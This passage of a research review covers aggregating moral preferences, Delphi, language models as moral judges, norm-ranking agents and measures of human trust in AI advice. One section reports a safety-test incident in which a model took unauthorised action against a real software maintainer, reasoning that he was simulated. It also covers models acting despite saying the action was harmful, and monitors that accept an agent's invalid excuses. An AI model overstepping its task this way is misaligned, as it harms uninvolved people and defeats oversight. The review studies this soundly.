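Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's answers into one set of scores. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), pointed out that pooling assumes people's preferences are similar enough for one set of scores to represent them, but the answers had varied greatly.

Noothigattu and colleagues instead fitted weights for each voter and averaged them. They describe the result as a voting system because the averaged model can generate the rankings that a population of voters would give. But they prove that the option with the highest average score would win or tie under any common voting rule, so the car can choose that option without holding a vote.

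Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how averaging affects a minority. Their simplified model has two groups, everyone within a group has the same weights, and people report their weights directly. The table applies their model to a minority of 30%. Disputed cases are those where the groups would choose differently.

| How the system combines people | Share of disputed cases in which the minority prevails |
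|---|---|
| Majority vote on each case | 0% |
| Median of each weight | 0% |
| Average weights, if the groups disagree on half of all cases | 26% |
| Average weights, if the groups disagree on five-sixths of all cases | 13% |
| One person's weights, chosen at random | 30% |

Averaging gives the minority less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. The minority still does better than it would under a majority vote on each case. However, people can manipulate an average by exaggerating. If the majority knows what the minority will report, it can exaggerate enough in the other direction to cancel the minority's influence. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever neither group would gain by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case.

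Letting one randomly chosen person decide gives a minority, on average, influence exactly in proportion to its size, and nobody gains by lying about their views. But the result depends heavily on who is chosen, and few people would want one stranger's views to determine how a car behaves in every crash.

Another option is to share influence across a series of decisions, so that a group that keeps losing eventually gets its way on something. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested such rules on the Moral Machine data, using a model of each country's preferences. A single model trained on everyone's preferences performed much like approval voting, which suggests that it leaned towards majority opinion. Sharing influence makes sense for an office agent that schedules hundreds of meetings, but it is harder to defend in kidney allocation, where a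 patient could miss out on a transplant because it was another group's turn.

A designer can also keep a separate model for each person. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) found that individual models predicted kidney choices better than group models in two datasets. Someone with unusual views then gets a system that reflects those views.

However, a separate model for each person needs many answers from that person. The Moral Machine collected an average of 14 comparisons per visitor, while Cousins and colleagues used 300 or more per person. With only 14 answers, a model may just predict what the group would say. In *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) trained a neural network on simulated Moral Machine participants, then adjusted it with eight answers from each individual. The adjustment did not significantly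 change its accuracy.

Separate models of each person's judgement also can't settle a decision that people share. The kidney can go to only one patient, and a care robot can't both tell the daughter about a missed tablet and keep it from her. If a hospital followed the model of whichever doctor was on duty, a patient's chances would depend on the rota. The hospital would still need to combine its doctors' judgements, and however fairly it did so, the result would describe those judgements without showing whether they are right.

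### The same verdict by another route

Keswani and colleagues ended their interviews by asking whether AI could help medical staff allocate kidneys. Thirteen of the 20 participants thought it might be useful, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One worried that such systems "don't think like a human" and might rank priorities differently.

Keswani and colleagues read this as a concern about how a machine reaches its decision, separate from whether the decision is right. The participant's words also fit a simpler worry, that the machine would have different priorities and so choose the wrong patient. Another participant wanted to leave "the cold math" to a computer to avoid feeling guilty, and would trust its answer if they knew someone had programmed it to weigh the criteria fairly. A third found a system without empathy the most frightening prospect. Twenty interviews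 are too few to estimate how common each view is.

How a model reaches its verdicts matters even to someone who cares only about the verdicts, because two models can agree on every test case and differ on the next patient. A linear model and a "none or any" rule could both favour patients with one dependant over patients with none. Nobody would notice the difference between them until a patient with four dependants was compared with a patient with one, when the linear model would favour the first and the rule would treat them the same. A doctor who can see how a model treats each extra dependant can object before such a case arises, which is much harder to do with a neural network, even one with the same test score.

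A faithful copy of someone's reasoning includes the shortcuts they take to make a hard decision easier. One interviewee chose a patient who had a dependant and would gain ten years of life, rather than one who would gain twenty, then said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Such shortcuts ignore information to reduce the person's effort or distress, which a machine doesn't need to do.

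One person may ignore the number of dependants on principle, because losing a parent is terrible however many children are left, and another may ignore it because they are tired of comparing numbers. Their choices could be identical, so a designer can't learn which shortcuts to copy from pairwise comparisons alone. She has to ask people for their reasons, and whether they would still use the shortcut if they had more time.

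## Language models as moral judges and as agents

Pairwise comparisons only work once a designer has reduced each case to a few features, such as age or number of dependants. A language model can take a case described in ordinary words, so it suits an AI teammate that will meet situations nobody listed in advance. The model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which includes a lot of writing about right and wrong, so it can produce a moral verdict before anyone has trained it to. Developers then adjust its verdicts by training it on labelled judgements, a stated moral preference or written principles.

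### Delphi and its 1.7 million judgements

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. A user types in an everyday situation and gets back a short moral verdict. Its verdicts are that killing a bear is wrong, killing one to save a child is okay, and killing one to please a child is wrong.

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) assembled 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations from four existing datasets and trained a language model, Delphi, to predict them. Most of the judgements came from white, educated crowdworkers in the United States.

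On situations held back from training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 and 60.2% for GPT-3. But GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, and Delphi reached 86.9% with only a thousandth of its training data. Much of the gap between the systems probably comes from exposure to how these crowdworkers grade situations rather than from better moral judgement.

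Delphi's mistakes were easy to find. According to the Carnegie Council, it judged spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay, but spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors soon drew out racist and sexist verdicts, and the website carried a disclaimer within days. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reported that the system had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry. Delphi also called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

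To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi wrongly disagreed with 1.3% of these statements, and with about 6% of those about groups such as poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the errors may therefore have been descriptions of how the world treats people rather than opinions about how it should treat them.

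### Is crowd opinion ethics?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, called systems like Delphi "unsafe at any accuracy". They argued that such a system at best reproduces what one population thought at one time. Much of Delphi's material came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Some of its answers were not moral judgements. For instance, its answer for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "bad", which is sound medical advice.

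Their main objection, which would apply even to perfect data, was that people work out ethics through argument, and an average of existing opinions cannot replace that process because a minority may later persuade the majority. They also rejected the claim that Delphi is purely descriptive, because answering "it's wrong" tells the user what to do, whereas a survey can simply report that most people disapprove.

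Jiang and colleagues reply that they set out to predict judgements and do not necessarily endorse them. They compare their method to John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. Rawls later expanded this proposal into reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues agree that a moral machine needs principles to correct the crowd's judgements.

They tried two ways of adding the correction. In one, they collected new judgements on questions that the public demonstration had got wrong, which cut the error rate on human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. In the other, a program splits a case into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each part and on paraphrases of the whole. It adds verdicts from ten general moral rules, such as a rule against killing, and looks for the answer that best fits them all. This method is meant for questions like whether genocide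 is acceptable if it creates jobs, where a favourable verdict on the jobs should not decide the answer.

Both corrections are sensible, but they support much of the critics' argument, because someone had to decide which of the crowd's verdicts were errors and which ten rules to trust. Talat and colleagues would presumably ask who made those decisions and how anyone affected could object.

### Training on a preference or on written principles

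A designer who already knows which moral preference an agent should have doesn't need to collect judgements from a crowd. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small set of examples) to make a self-interested agent and a moral one. The self-interested agent maximises its own payoff. The moral agent's choices also depend on what would happen if everyone acted as it does, much as in the universalization test.

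The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, whose work Lu and colleagues draw on, express this kind of morality as

U = (1 − κ) × π(*x*, *y*) + κ × π(*x*, *x*),

where π(*x*, *y*) is the agent's payoff when it does *x* and the other person does *y*, and κ runs from 0 (pure self-interest) to 1 (pure universalization). Suppose two people each choose whether to cooperate. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they don't, while someone who cheats a cooperative partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0. Against a cooperative partner, cooperating is worth 3 and cheating is worth 5 − 4κ, so the agent cooperates if κ is above one half.

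Lu and colleagues worked out the best choices for a self-interested agent and a moral agent in three simple economic games, then trained GPT-4o on each set of choices and the reasoning behind them. They tested both resulting agents on driverless-car dilemmas from the Moral Machine literature. Both endorsed cars that save the most lives. When family members would be the passengers at risk, the self-interested agent became less willing to buy such a car, while the moral agent's answer stayed the same. The original GPT-4o consistently put other people ahead of itself.

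People in earlier surveys answered more like the self-interested agent. They approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers but preferred not to ride in one. The moral agent is more consistent than those people, but it is disputable whether it is more moral, since many people think parents should put their own children first.

The preference learned in training on a few games also carried over to a task that looked quite different, a simulated market where two sellers set prices repeatedly. When the prompt implicitly encouraged the sellers to collude, the original model charged close to the monopoly price and the moral agent charged the least of the three.

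Written principles are a third way to shape a model's verdicts. Anthropic trains its Claude models with Constitutional AI, a method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles, then learns from the improved versions. In deliberative alignment, which Lu and colleagues compare with their own method, developers train a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers.

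Anyone can read the principles and object to them, which is much harder to do with 1.7 million judgements. But a principle such as "respect people's privacy" doesn't settle whether the care robot should tell the daughter about a missed tablet. The model has to interpret the principle, and people can't tell from reading it how the model will do so.

### How closely do models agree with people?

Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, tested whether AI systems are as coldly utilitarian as people often expect. They gave 12 dilemmas to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet that 1,675 Iranian bilinguals had answered in earlier studies. In some, a hospital director could take a patient off a ventilator to save five other people. Others were more ordinary, such as whether to keep the money in a lost wallet or lie on a CV.

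Both models switched between utilitarian and deontological answers depending on the details, as people do. However, the models were already old when the study appeared, and the human participants were mostly Muslims from one country, so a close match with them would be weak evidence that the models agree with anyone else.

Other studies have found that models behave more kindly than people. Barabadi and colleagues cite one in which models were more altruistic than people in collective action problems, but also more inclined to do nothing rather than act. Lu and colleagues found that the original GPT-4o cooperated too readily in economic games and gave little weight to its own payoff. An AI teammate with these tendencies might be pleasant to work with but slow to step in when someone needs help.

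Agreement is also hard to interpret on questions that divide people, because a model that sides with a narrow majority counts as a match. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning, adds that most tests check whether models share people's broad values, and few check whether models can apply a moral principle correctly to a particular case.

### Moral performance and moral competence

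A model could give acceptable answers for bad reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws on Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is giving them for morally appropriate reasons. They warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

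Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether a model's choices fit some ranking of moral values, which competence seems to require. They should fit one if the model really weighs the values against one another. Suppose a model judges that traumatising civilians is worse than betraying an ally, that betraying an ally is worse than destroying a religious site, and that destroying the site is worse than traumatising civilians. Each judgement might sound reasonable, but no ranking could produce all three.

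Five models judged which of two wrongs was worse, such as a physical injury or an act of disloyalty. The wrongs had six levels of severity, and each pair appeared in both orders, which made 60 sets of choices. The model's choices leaned towards a single ranking in 36 sets, but they followed one firmly, with at least 90% probability on every pair, in only 8. Six of these came from GPT-5.2.

Only 13 of the 60 sets of choices looked like a mixture of consistent rankings. One could defend a model that has no single ranking because it represents several moral outlooks, but its choices should then show such a mixture.

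Reversing the order in which the wrongs appeared changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok moved physical harm from the worst wrong to the second least bad. People are also sensitive to order, but a nurse could hardly rely on a care robot whose verdict depended on whether she mentioned privacy or health first. A designer could ask every question in both orders and treat conflicting answers as no answer.

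Researchers often average a model's answers, which can hide this problem completely. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to share almost the same ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, similar to most people's ranking. The invented numbers below show how this can happen.

| Probability of judging... | First set | Second set | Average |
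|---|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first set, the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In the second set, it reverses all three judgements. Yet averaging the two sets gives the ranking A, B, C, which the model never followed.

Wasson and colleagues had the models answer without reasoning first and read each choice from the probabilities of the first word. Models that reason before answering can reach different conclusions, so these results are about snap judgements.

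Other recent work is more encouraging. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) had leading models write marking schemes for moral analyses of cases, and their schemes included 83% to 89% of the considerations in human-written ones. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested eight models on 1,000 short cases, altered in ways that should not affect the moral verdict. The alterations changed how many relevant features the models listed, but its overall assessment was optimistic.

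These findings can all be true because noticing a consideration is different from weighing it. A model might reliably mention both the elderly man's privacy and his health, then favour whichever came first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that competence in a stronger sense would also include motivation, responsibility and concern for others, which current models lack. Of these, motivation matters most for a teammate that acts, because a moral verdict is useful only if it affects what the teammate does.

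### Agents that rank their norms

In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 98 small simulated worlds in which a robot has to reach a goal while a runaway trolley threatens people, animals or other robots. Their agents learn by trial and error and are not language models. They earn points for reaching the goal and lose points for delay or being hit.

A designer gives the agent a "morality chain", which is a list of norms in strict order of priority. Each norm gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent keeps it, and an overall score combines them using very unequal weights. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. Each norm above it has the weight

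*w* = (sum of all lower weights + 1) / β,

where β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that the designer cares about. If β is 0.01, two norms get weights of 200 and 1, and a third norm above them would get 20,200. Even a tiny improvement on a higher norm then outweighs everything below it.

In one world, the robot can do nothing and let five people die, pull a lever so that three others die instead, or push one bystander in front of the trolley. The table applies the formula to these options under two possible rankings.

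| Action | Deaths | Score if "cause no direct personal harm" comes first | Score if "minimise deaths" comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The ranking determines whether the robot should push anyone, so a designer can state her moral priorities in one line and see their effect. But under the first ranking, doing nothing scores only 0.002 less than pulling the lever, although two more people die, so an agent with an almost perfect score might still be letting people die unnecessarily.

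Rosen and colleagues compared several ways of training the agents. The table gives average scores for four of the 14 combinations of world and ranking they report.

| World and top priority | Task reward only | Penalty for violations | Limit on violations (CPO) | Limit on violations (PPO-Lag) | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or switch, no direct harm | 0.413 | 0.931 | 0.704 | 0.347 | 0.467 |
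| Push or switch, fewest deaths | 0.163 | 0.946 | 0.873 | 0.037 | 0.249 |
| Complex switching problem, fewest deaths | 0.042 | 0.786 | 0.470 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| Push, switch or self-sacrifice, no direct harm | 0.192 | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.625 | 0.955 |

Agents that lost points for each violation did best in all 14 combinations. Agents trained only on the task protected themselves but did badly at protecting people. The last row again shows the weakness of the scoring. An agent moving at random scored 0.955 and beat both methods that limit violations, probably because it rarely managed to push anybody.

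A strict order of duties also rules out compromise. If causing no direct harm ranks first, the robot must not push one person to save five, or even five thousand. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that such an order also cannot represent tragic dilemmas, in which two duties are equally strong.

### When to depart from an instruction

An instruction gives an agent an additional duty. In *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026), a user tells a rescue vehicle to fetch a particular victim, and the vehicle may come across others on the way. It also has a norm against entering hazardous areas. The paper compares five designs in 1,000 random scenarios, each with five victims who could be rescued only before a deadline.

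The simplest design just follows the instruction. A utilitarian design makes a detour if picking up another victim would improve its score, and a deontic design replaces any step into a hazard with a safer one if it can. A fourth design combines these two rules. The "dutiful" design adds a further test. It makes a detour only if

- the detour breaks no norm,
- the assigned victim can still be saved, and
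- the detour improves the score.

The table gives results for the version in which hazards did not slow the vehicle down.

| Design | Helps others on the way | Avoids hazards | Protects the assignment | Saved the assigned victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 51% |
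| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81% |

The dutiful vehicle kept its promise to one victim and still rescued more people in total than the utilitarian-deontic vehicle, an average of 1.54 compared with 1.36.

This reflects badly on the researchers' version of utilitarianism more than on utilitarianism itself. Their formula gives 50 points for picking someone up and subtracts a point for each unit of time, but it leaves out anything that happens after the pickup, including the assigned victim's death if the detour leads to it. A utilitarian vehicle that took later consequences into account would refuse many of the same detours as the dutiful one.

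Avoiding hazards also meant saving fewer victims in this version, where hazards did not slow the vehicle and avoiding them protected nobody. The amoral vehicle saved every assigned victim, while the deontic and dutiful vehicles lost 19% of theirs. When hazards did slow the vehicle, the deontic vehicle saved 81% of assigned victims and the amoral one 73%, so whether such a rule makes sense depends on what the hazard would do.

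These vehicles never have to refuse a wrongful order, because the instruction is always to save somebody. The same tests could still help the office agent decide whether to cancel a colleague's hospital appointment in order to move a meeting. Cancelling it would fail the first test, so the agent should look for another slot and must refuse if there isn't one. The published rules include no step for telling the user about a refusal, though a manager would surely want to know promptly.

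### Knowing that it is wrong and doing it anyway

A language model might pass every test of moral judgement and still act badly. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concerns a cybersecurity test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran in July 2026. During the test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with it. The model had stated that the person was a simulated part of the test. No real-world harm resulted.

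Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation to find out whether this was an honest mistake (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was real and outside the exercise. Once about four had been added, the model usually said, if asked directly, that going ahead would harm a real person and exceed its task. But when it carried on with the task without being asked, it went ahead in every trial, even with all 16. An explicit note not to proceed stopped it in 22 of 25 trials.

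Six of the seven models in this experiment often went ahead in circumstances where, when asked, they said that going ahead would cause real harm. The size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on how the researchers worded the question. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, did not go ahead, but it also showed more signs of suspecting a test and might behave differently without that suspicion.

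In many cases the models made no moral judgement during the task. Among runs where the model went ahead, only 11% to 57%, depending on the model, included any reasoning about harm to real people. When Mythos 5 explained why it thought the maintainer was simulated, it often gave reasons that proved nothing, and every clearly invalid reason favoured carrying on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. Anthropic found a similar bias in separate incidents.

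They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks, and that the model's moral training carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult work. Their evidence is indirect, because they could not examine the training. All their experiments involved cybersecurity, so the gap might be larger or smaller in a care robot.

A model's good conduct can also be misleading about how safe it is. In a further test with 100 simulated scenarios, GPT-5.5 never completed the harmful action, while Opus 5 completed it in 1% of runs. But GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as its reasons for stopping, whereas Opus 5 mostly reasoned that the action was harmful or outside its task. Opus 5 is therefore the safer of the two if the obstacles disappear.

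An agent's answers to a questionnaire about moral dilemmas are weak evidence of how it will behave, even if they closely match people's answers. Researchers need to observe the agent on long tasks in which the wrong action would help it finish. Ranking its norms would not be enough to prevent harm either, because an agent that puts "do not harm people" first can still harm someone if it can conclude that the person isn't real.

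A separate program could check each serious action before the agent takes it, as Arkin's governor does for weapons. It would not have the agent's goal of finishing the task. But Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor may accept the agent's invalid reasons, so the program needs its own source of facts. Before the office agent cancels an appointment, for instance, the program should look up whose appointment it is and whether that person has agreed to cancel, and ignore the agent's explanation of why they won't mind.

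## Measuring trust and whether it is deserved

People who see only a model's answers to moral questions may trust it more than its conduct deserves. To find out, researchers have to measure both that trust and the quality of the model's moral decisions. They have many ways to measure trust, but no agreed way to score a moral decision.

### Asking people about their trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask, "Do you trust this robot?" The answers are hard to compare, because one person may be thinking about whether the robot remembers their tablets and another about whether it keeps secrets. Malle and Ullman think a single question can be enough if it names the task, such as telling the nurse about a missed dose.

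When researchers can't name the task in advance, they can use Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. People rate how well 20 words or phrases describe the machine. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the words and phrases.

| Type of trust | Subscale | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
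| Performance | Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral | Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
| Moral | Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral | Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

"Transparent" here means candid, not open to technical inspection. A ten-item version of the questionnaire lets researchers repeat it during a task without people answering mindlessly.

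People can also answer "Does Not Fit", and they do so more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items. The average score leaves these answers out. If half the people who meet a care robot give it a high score for integrity and the other half say the word doesn't apply, the average is high even though half of them thought a robot couldn't have integrity. Researchers should report how many people answered "Does Not Fit" as well as the average.

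The five subscales may carry less information than they seem to, because people who rate a machine highly on one tend to rate it highly on the others (correlations are often above 0.5). However, in Ullman's doctoral research, learning that an agent was kind changed its benevolence score more than its other scores. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) makes the more basic criticism that the online word-sorting studies behind the questionnaire may not have produced a measure that works when people deal with an actual robot.

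Many other questionnaires barely cover morality. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 scales, only six of which have items on both performance and morality. One widely used scale combines ratings of "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" into a single total, so a dependable machine and an honest one could get the same score.

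### Watching what people do

Researchers can also ask people whether they would hand a decision to the machine, or give them a real chance to do so. This comes closer to Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, because the person accepts being vulnerable to what the machine does. But people also delegate to save effort or avoid blame. Everett and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to cheat in a die-rolling task when they could delegate their decision to an opaque algorithm. Those who delegated in order to cheat presumably did not do so because they believed the algorithm had integrity.

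Reliance is easier to observe than trust. The agreement fraction is the share of recommendations that a person follows, but it includes cases where the person would have made the same decision alone. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people therefore decided first, saw the advice and then decided again. This let researchers calculate the switch fraction, or how often people changed their answers.

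For answers on a numerical scale, there is also the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people move towards the advice. It is usually calculated as

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose a nurse would wait 60 minutes before reporting a missed dose, the system recommends 20, and she settles on 30. The weight of advice is (30 − 60) / (20 − 60), or 0.75, meaning she moved three quarters of the way towards the system's recommendation.

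These figures don't show why she moved. She may have trusted the system, found its reason convincing or worried about what her manager would say.

### Less trusted but just as persuasive

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, compared what people thought of a moral adviser with how much its advice changed their judgements. Their three UK studies used everyday dilemmas between helping oneself and helping others. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer willing to pay $300. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

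In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants were told it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a philosophy PhD. Each participant received either only selfish advice or only altruistic advice.

People who got selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who got altruistic advice, and it made no significant difference whether the adviser was labelled as a philosopher or as ChatGPT. Participants still rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (58 against 51 out of 100), but as more trustworthy only when the advice was altruistic.

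The first study is too small to show that the two advisers were equally persuasive. Its margin of error leaves room for one label to have been around 10 points more persuasive than the other, which is large next to an effect of 13. But other research points the same way:

- *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covered 6,896 people in 12 countries. They trusted human advisers more, particularly when the advice was utilitarian, but still moved their judgements towards the AI system's advice.
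- Wolff found no meaningful difference in persuasiveness between AI and human advisers in four studies for a dissertation.
- In an older study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, people in India had more confidence in human experts' abilities and people in OECD countries had more in AI. Neither group showed much preference for one kind of adviser's advice.

In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, tried a system called AdviceAI, and then answered the dilemma again after reading its advice. During the trial, AdviceAI gave some people useful advice, but the researchers had instructed the underlying model to give others advice that only looked useful. It told someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plant. Everyone received equally sensible advice on the dilemma itself.

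After two questions, people rated the bad system's quality at −33 and the good system's at 38, on a scale from −50 to 50. At the end, they still trusted the bad system less and said they were less willing to follow it, but they followed it just as much. Selfish advice moved answers about 18 points towards the selfish option in both groups.

This is stronger evidence than the first study's. Among people who had used the good system, those who got selfish advice and those who got altruistic advice moved 24 points apart. Given the margin of error, a bad record could have reduced that gap by at most about 5 points. People may also have partly forgiven the bad system once it gave them a sensible answer, since its quality rating rose to about 0.

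The third study tested whether people responded to the reasons in the advice. All 663 participants got selfish advice. One group got the original reasons, another got a neutral restatement of the dilemma instead, and a third got absurd reasons. These included claims that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated, and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

Advice without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. The published averages imply that advice with good reasons moved them roughly 10 points. That difference was not significant, though the reasons may have helped a little. Advice with absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal in their pre-registration, so other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on it.

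The researchers conclude that people defer to a machine's moral advice as long as it seems good enough. But participants rated the good reasons as more convincing and said these had made them rethink their answers more.

Another possible explanation is that the recommendation simply encouraged people to act on a reason they already knew. Anyone who has read the laptop dilemma knows the main reason for selling to the stranger, which is the extra $100, so spelling it out would add little. A better test would use dilemmas in which the adviser raises a moral consideration that the user has missed.

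Moving a slider also costs nothing. People might be more careful if their own uncle were waiting for the laptop.

### A robot in a smoky corridor

An older experiment put people in what seemed to be real danger, though it tested a robot's navigation, not its moral judgement. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a study of 42 volunteers, mostly college students. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led them to a conference room. In some trials it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. In others it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

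Smoke then filled the corridor and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway the volunteers had entered through. They all followed it, however badly it had performed earlier. People questioned the robot only when it also made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

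The researchers suspected that people under time pressure treated the robot as an authority. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes, so asking people to imagine a fire would have poorly predicted what they did in the smoke.

### Accepting the right advice

If people can follow a machine they distrust, changing how much they trust it may not make them safer. Researchers usually aim instead for calibrated trust, which matches how trustworthy the system is. They often test it by comparing people's reliance on the system's advice with the quality of that advice.

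Suppose a hospital's AI teammate makes 80 sound recommendations and 20 unsound ones. Researchers can measure a nurse's over-reliance as the share of unsound recommendations she accepts, and her under-reliance as the share of sound ones she rejects. The table compares three nurses, counting a decision as correct when the nurse accepts a sound recommendation or rejects an unsound one.

| Nurse | Sound ones accepted | Unsound ones accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct decisions |
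|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Judges each case | 70 | 5 | 25% | 12.5% | 85 |
| Accepts 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% | 68 |

The nurse who accepts 80 at random makes the most mistakes, even though she seems perfectly calibrated because she follows the system exactly as often as it is right. People need to be able to tell sound advice from unsound advice, and an overall trust rating can't measure whether they can.

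The best strategy also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The nurse who accepts everything wrongly accepts 20 pieces of advice, while the one who judges each case wrongly accepts 5 and wrongly rejects 10. Accepting everything is better only if a wrong rejection is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrong acceptance. That could be true of advice to call an ambulance, but probably not of advice to override a patient's wishes.

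The definition of reliance also affects the result. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where the person initially disagreed with the system. Suppose the nurse who judges each case had already reached the same conclusion on 50 of the 70 sound recommendations she accepted, and on 3 of the 5 unsound ones. Excluding those cases leaves 17 unsound recommendations, of which she accepted 2, and 30 sound ones, of which she rejected 10. Her over-reliance falls from 25% to 12% and her under-reliance rises from 12.5% to 33%, so by this measure her main problem is too little trust.

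### Who decides which advice was sound?

These calculations require someone to judge which recommendations are sound. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibrating trust requires a way to know which outputs are correct, a stable benchmark, and a fixed set of goals and options. Moral cases often lack all three.

Suppose an ethics panel decided which recommendations were sound, and the 10 sound ones that the careful nurse rejected all advised telling relatives something a patient wanted kept private. After thinking it over, she still believes that telling them would have been wrong. By her standard, only 70 recommendations were sound, so the same decisions now give an under-reliance rate of zero instead of 12.5% and an over-reliance rate of 17% (5 of 30) instead of 25%.

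An expert panel can consider each case carefully and give its reasons. But the ethicists who tested GenEth disagreed about some cases, especially those involving refused treatment, so another panel might give the same system a different score. Experts may also overlook what matters to patients.

The user's considered view is a better standard for decisions about the user's own life, such as how much privacy an elderly man gives up in return for help, than for decisions whose consequences fall on someone else. That view can also shift, because advice may change the beliefs and goals people later use to judge the advice. In the study by Landes and colleagues, four sentences were enough to change people's answers, so a persuasive system could raise its own score by changing its users' views.

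Researchers could ask people for their views again some days after they see the advice, once they have heard the arguments on both sides. This would be better than judging by the views people held before the advice, because then every change of mind would count as a mistake, even when the advice pointed out something important.

Agreed rules, such as the law, hospital policy or a patient's recorded wishes, are the easiest standard to check. People can also use them to know in advance what to expect of the system. However, rules can conflict or fail to cover a case, and the people they affect may never have agreed to them.

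Scoring a model against public opinion instead would make its score depend on where the survey took place. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a language model's moral evaluations in several languages with the results of international values surveys. The model agreed most with people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries.

A hospital could calculate over-reliance and under-reliance only for cases where the panel, the considered views of those affected and the rules all agree. All three would probably reject advice to hide a drug in the food of a competent patient who has refused it. The hospital could report disputed cases separately and check whether the system's advice to the nurse marked the question as open.

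### What should researchers aim for?

Everett and colleagues propose six principles for understanding trust in AI. The table gives an example of each from their review.

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
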